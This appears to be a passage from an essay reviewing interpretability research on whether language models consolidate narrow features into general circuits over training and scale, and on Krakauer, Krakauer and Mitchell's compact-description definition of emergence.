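Pythia 1B went from near chance to above 90 percent on subject-verb agreement by 4 billion training tokens. Its accuracy then stayed about the same up to 286 billion tokens, but its features kept changing. One feature detected the word fragment "-ans", as in "vans". The shares of its effect at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens were 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15, so its effect fell by more than half between 4 and 286 billion tokens, while accuracy was flat. For a feature that detected prepositions, the shares were 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99.

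Bayazit and colleagues found a similar change in BLOOM 1B, a multilingual model. Early in training, it often had separate features for different languages, and later more of its features worked across several. The languages shared noticeably more of their top ten features at 341 billion tokens than at 55 billion, although accuracy was similar. For English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, the overlap had dipped slightly before then. Hindi and Arabic remained more separate, and the features Hindi shared with other languages were mostly low-level ones, such as punctuation detectors.

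These results resemble consolidation, since narrow features lost influence and broader ones gained it. But a general procedure for agreement must find the right subject as well as detect a broad class of words. Bayazit and colleagues also studied only one middle layer, so the narrow rules could have survived in others. They labeled the features by hand and mostly estimated their effects instead of removing each one.

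Other work confirms that multilingual models share circuits across languages, but the extent of the sharing is less clear. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports consistent circuits for equivalent queries in different languages, even in models without a dominant language. According to Willison (2025), a blogger who summarized Anthropic's research, Claude 3.5 Haiku also used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) tested subject-verb agreement in 29 languages and found only partial sharing. Models reused circuits most readily when the languages required the same grammatical operation. This would be expected if the circuits implement grammatical rules, but finding shared circuits in a trained model doesn't show that the model first had separate ones.

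### Reuse in larger models

If scale brings consolidation, larger models should use the same mechanism for more kinds of input. To test this directly, researchers would compare models of several sizes from one family on the same tasks, checking which neurons the tasks share and what happens when those neurons are disabled. Such comparisons are uncommon. Most circuit studies examine a single model, often at a single point in training, as Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*.

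Tigges and colleagues come fairly close. They found that models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters use broadly the same method for the Mary and John task, so larger models don't seem to switch to a different algorithm for it. There were small differences. For example, the smallest of these models lacked one type of repeat-detecting head. Circuits also tended to have more components in larger models, with correlations between model size and circuit size of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task. That doesn't look like consolidation into fewer parts, but larger models have more parts to begin with, and a circuit with more parts doesn't necessarily follow more rules.

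Most of the models also learned each task after a similar number of training tokens, and beyond a certain size, extra parameters stopped speeding up learning. On the Mary and John task, models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters learned about as fast as the one with 160 million. Baherwani and colleagues found that larger models acquire abilities earlier, but their models had at most 410 million parameters, so the finding may not hold at larger sizes.

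In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) studied how four models represent who did what to whom. The models had 0.4 to 57 million parameters, not counting those that convert tokens to vectors. Neurons that responded to the person or thing performing an action were important in the small models but interfered with the task in the large ones. Neurons that responded to times stayed important at every size. They conclude that larger models spread this information over more neurons. A spread-out representation could be more general or could belong to a larger collection of heuristics, and their result doesn't show which.

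There is also some evidence against consolidation during training. Li and Subramani followed OLMo-2-1B through pretraining and measured how often different examples of a task used the same heads and layers. Reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens and then declined. If the model had been merging many rules into one, reuse should probably have risen. But the model performed around chance for most of training, so it may not have had a working method to measure. I don't think these studies justify assuming that larger models reuse mechanisms more.

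### Emergence as a compact internal description

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, propose a definition of emergence that doesn't require a jump. In their view, a system has an emergent property when it can be described in a new, more compact way that still predicts what it does. For example, you could in principle describe a fluid by tracking every molecule, but fluid dynamics predicts its flow from a few bulk quantities, such as pressure and total mass.

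For a language model, they want evidence of a few internal variables that explain its behavior without reference to individual weights. They list five signs of emergence and say the term typically applies when at least some of them hold:

- adding more components produces a new internal organization with a simpler description;
- the system changes rapidly into an organization that permits a new description;
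- the system uses compressed internal representations;
- it develops a new set of building blocks for encoding regularities;
- abilities from one task help it solve different tasks.

A jump in test scores isn't enough to show consolidation. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a program that works only once its last loop is added. Its performance leaps at that point, but they wouldn't call the improvement emergent. By the same reasoning, the suddenness of induction heads wouldn't be evidence of emergence, though the fact that one short rule describes what the heads do with any pair of tokens might be.

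The new definition has advantages for studying consolidation because it doesn't depend on the metric or, unlike the usual definition, on who is making the forecast. The modular addition network fits it well, since five frequencies and a rule for combining angles predict the network's answers to all 12,769 sums.

The definition is much harder to apply to large models, because someone must first find the compact description. It also doesn't specify how compact the description must be. GPT-J's arithmetic looks fairly compact when described as a helix, but much less compact when described as hundreds of heuristic neurons. Krakauer and colleagues face the same problem with OthelloGPT, a transformer trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found what seemed to be a model of the board inside it, but a later study described that model as a large bag of heuristics. Krakauer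 and colleagues conclude that it is uncertain whether OthelloGPT's ability is truly emergent.

Their treatment of training is less convincing. They say we would hardly call a property emergent if extensive training had programmed it into the system. But nearly everything a language model can do comes from extensive training, including OthelloGPT's representation of the board. They allow for emergence in systems that learn, provided researchers identify both the overall property and the local mechanisms behind it. It is still unclear when training has "programmed" a property and when the property has emerged.

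The definition also leaves out surprise, which is much of the reason people worry about emergent abilities. If a model suddenly became able to break into computer systems through thousands of narrow rules, the ability might not be emergent in this sense, but the model's developer would still need to know about it.

A compact mechanism also does not have to replace older ones. A network could learn a general procedure for addition, use it on long numbers and keep its old heuristics for short ones. The new procedure could be emergent by Krakauer and colleagues' definition, but the network would have more mechanisms than before.
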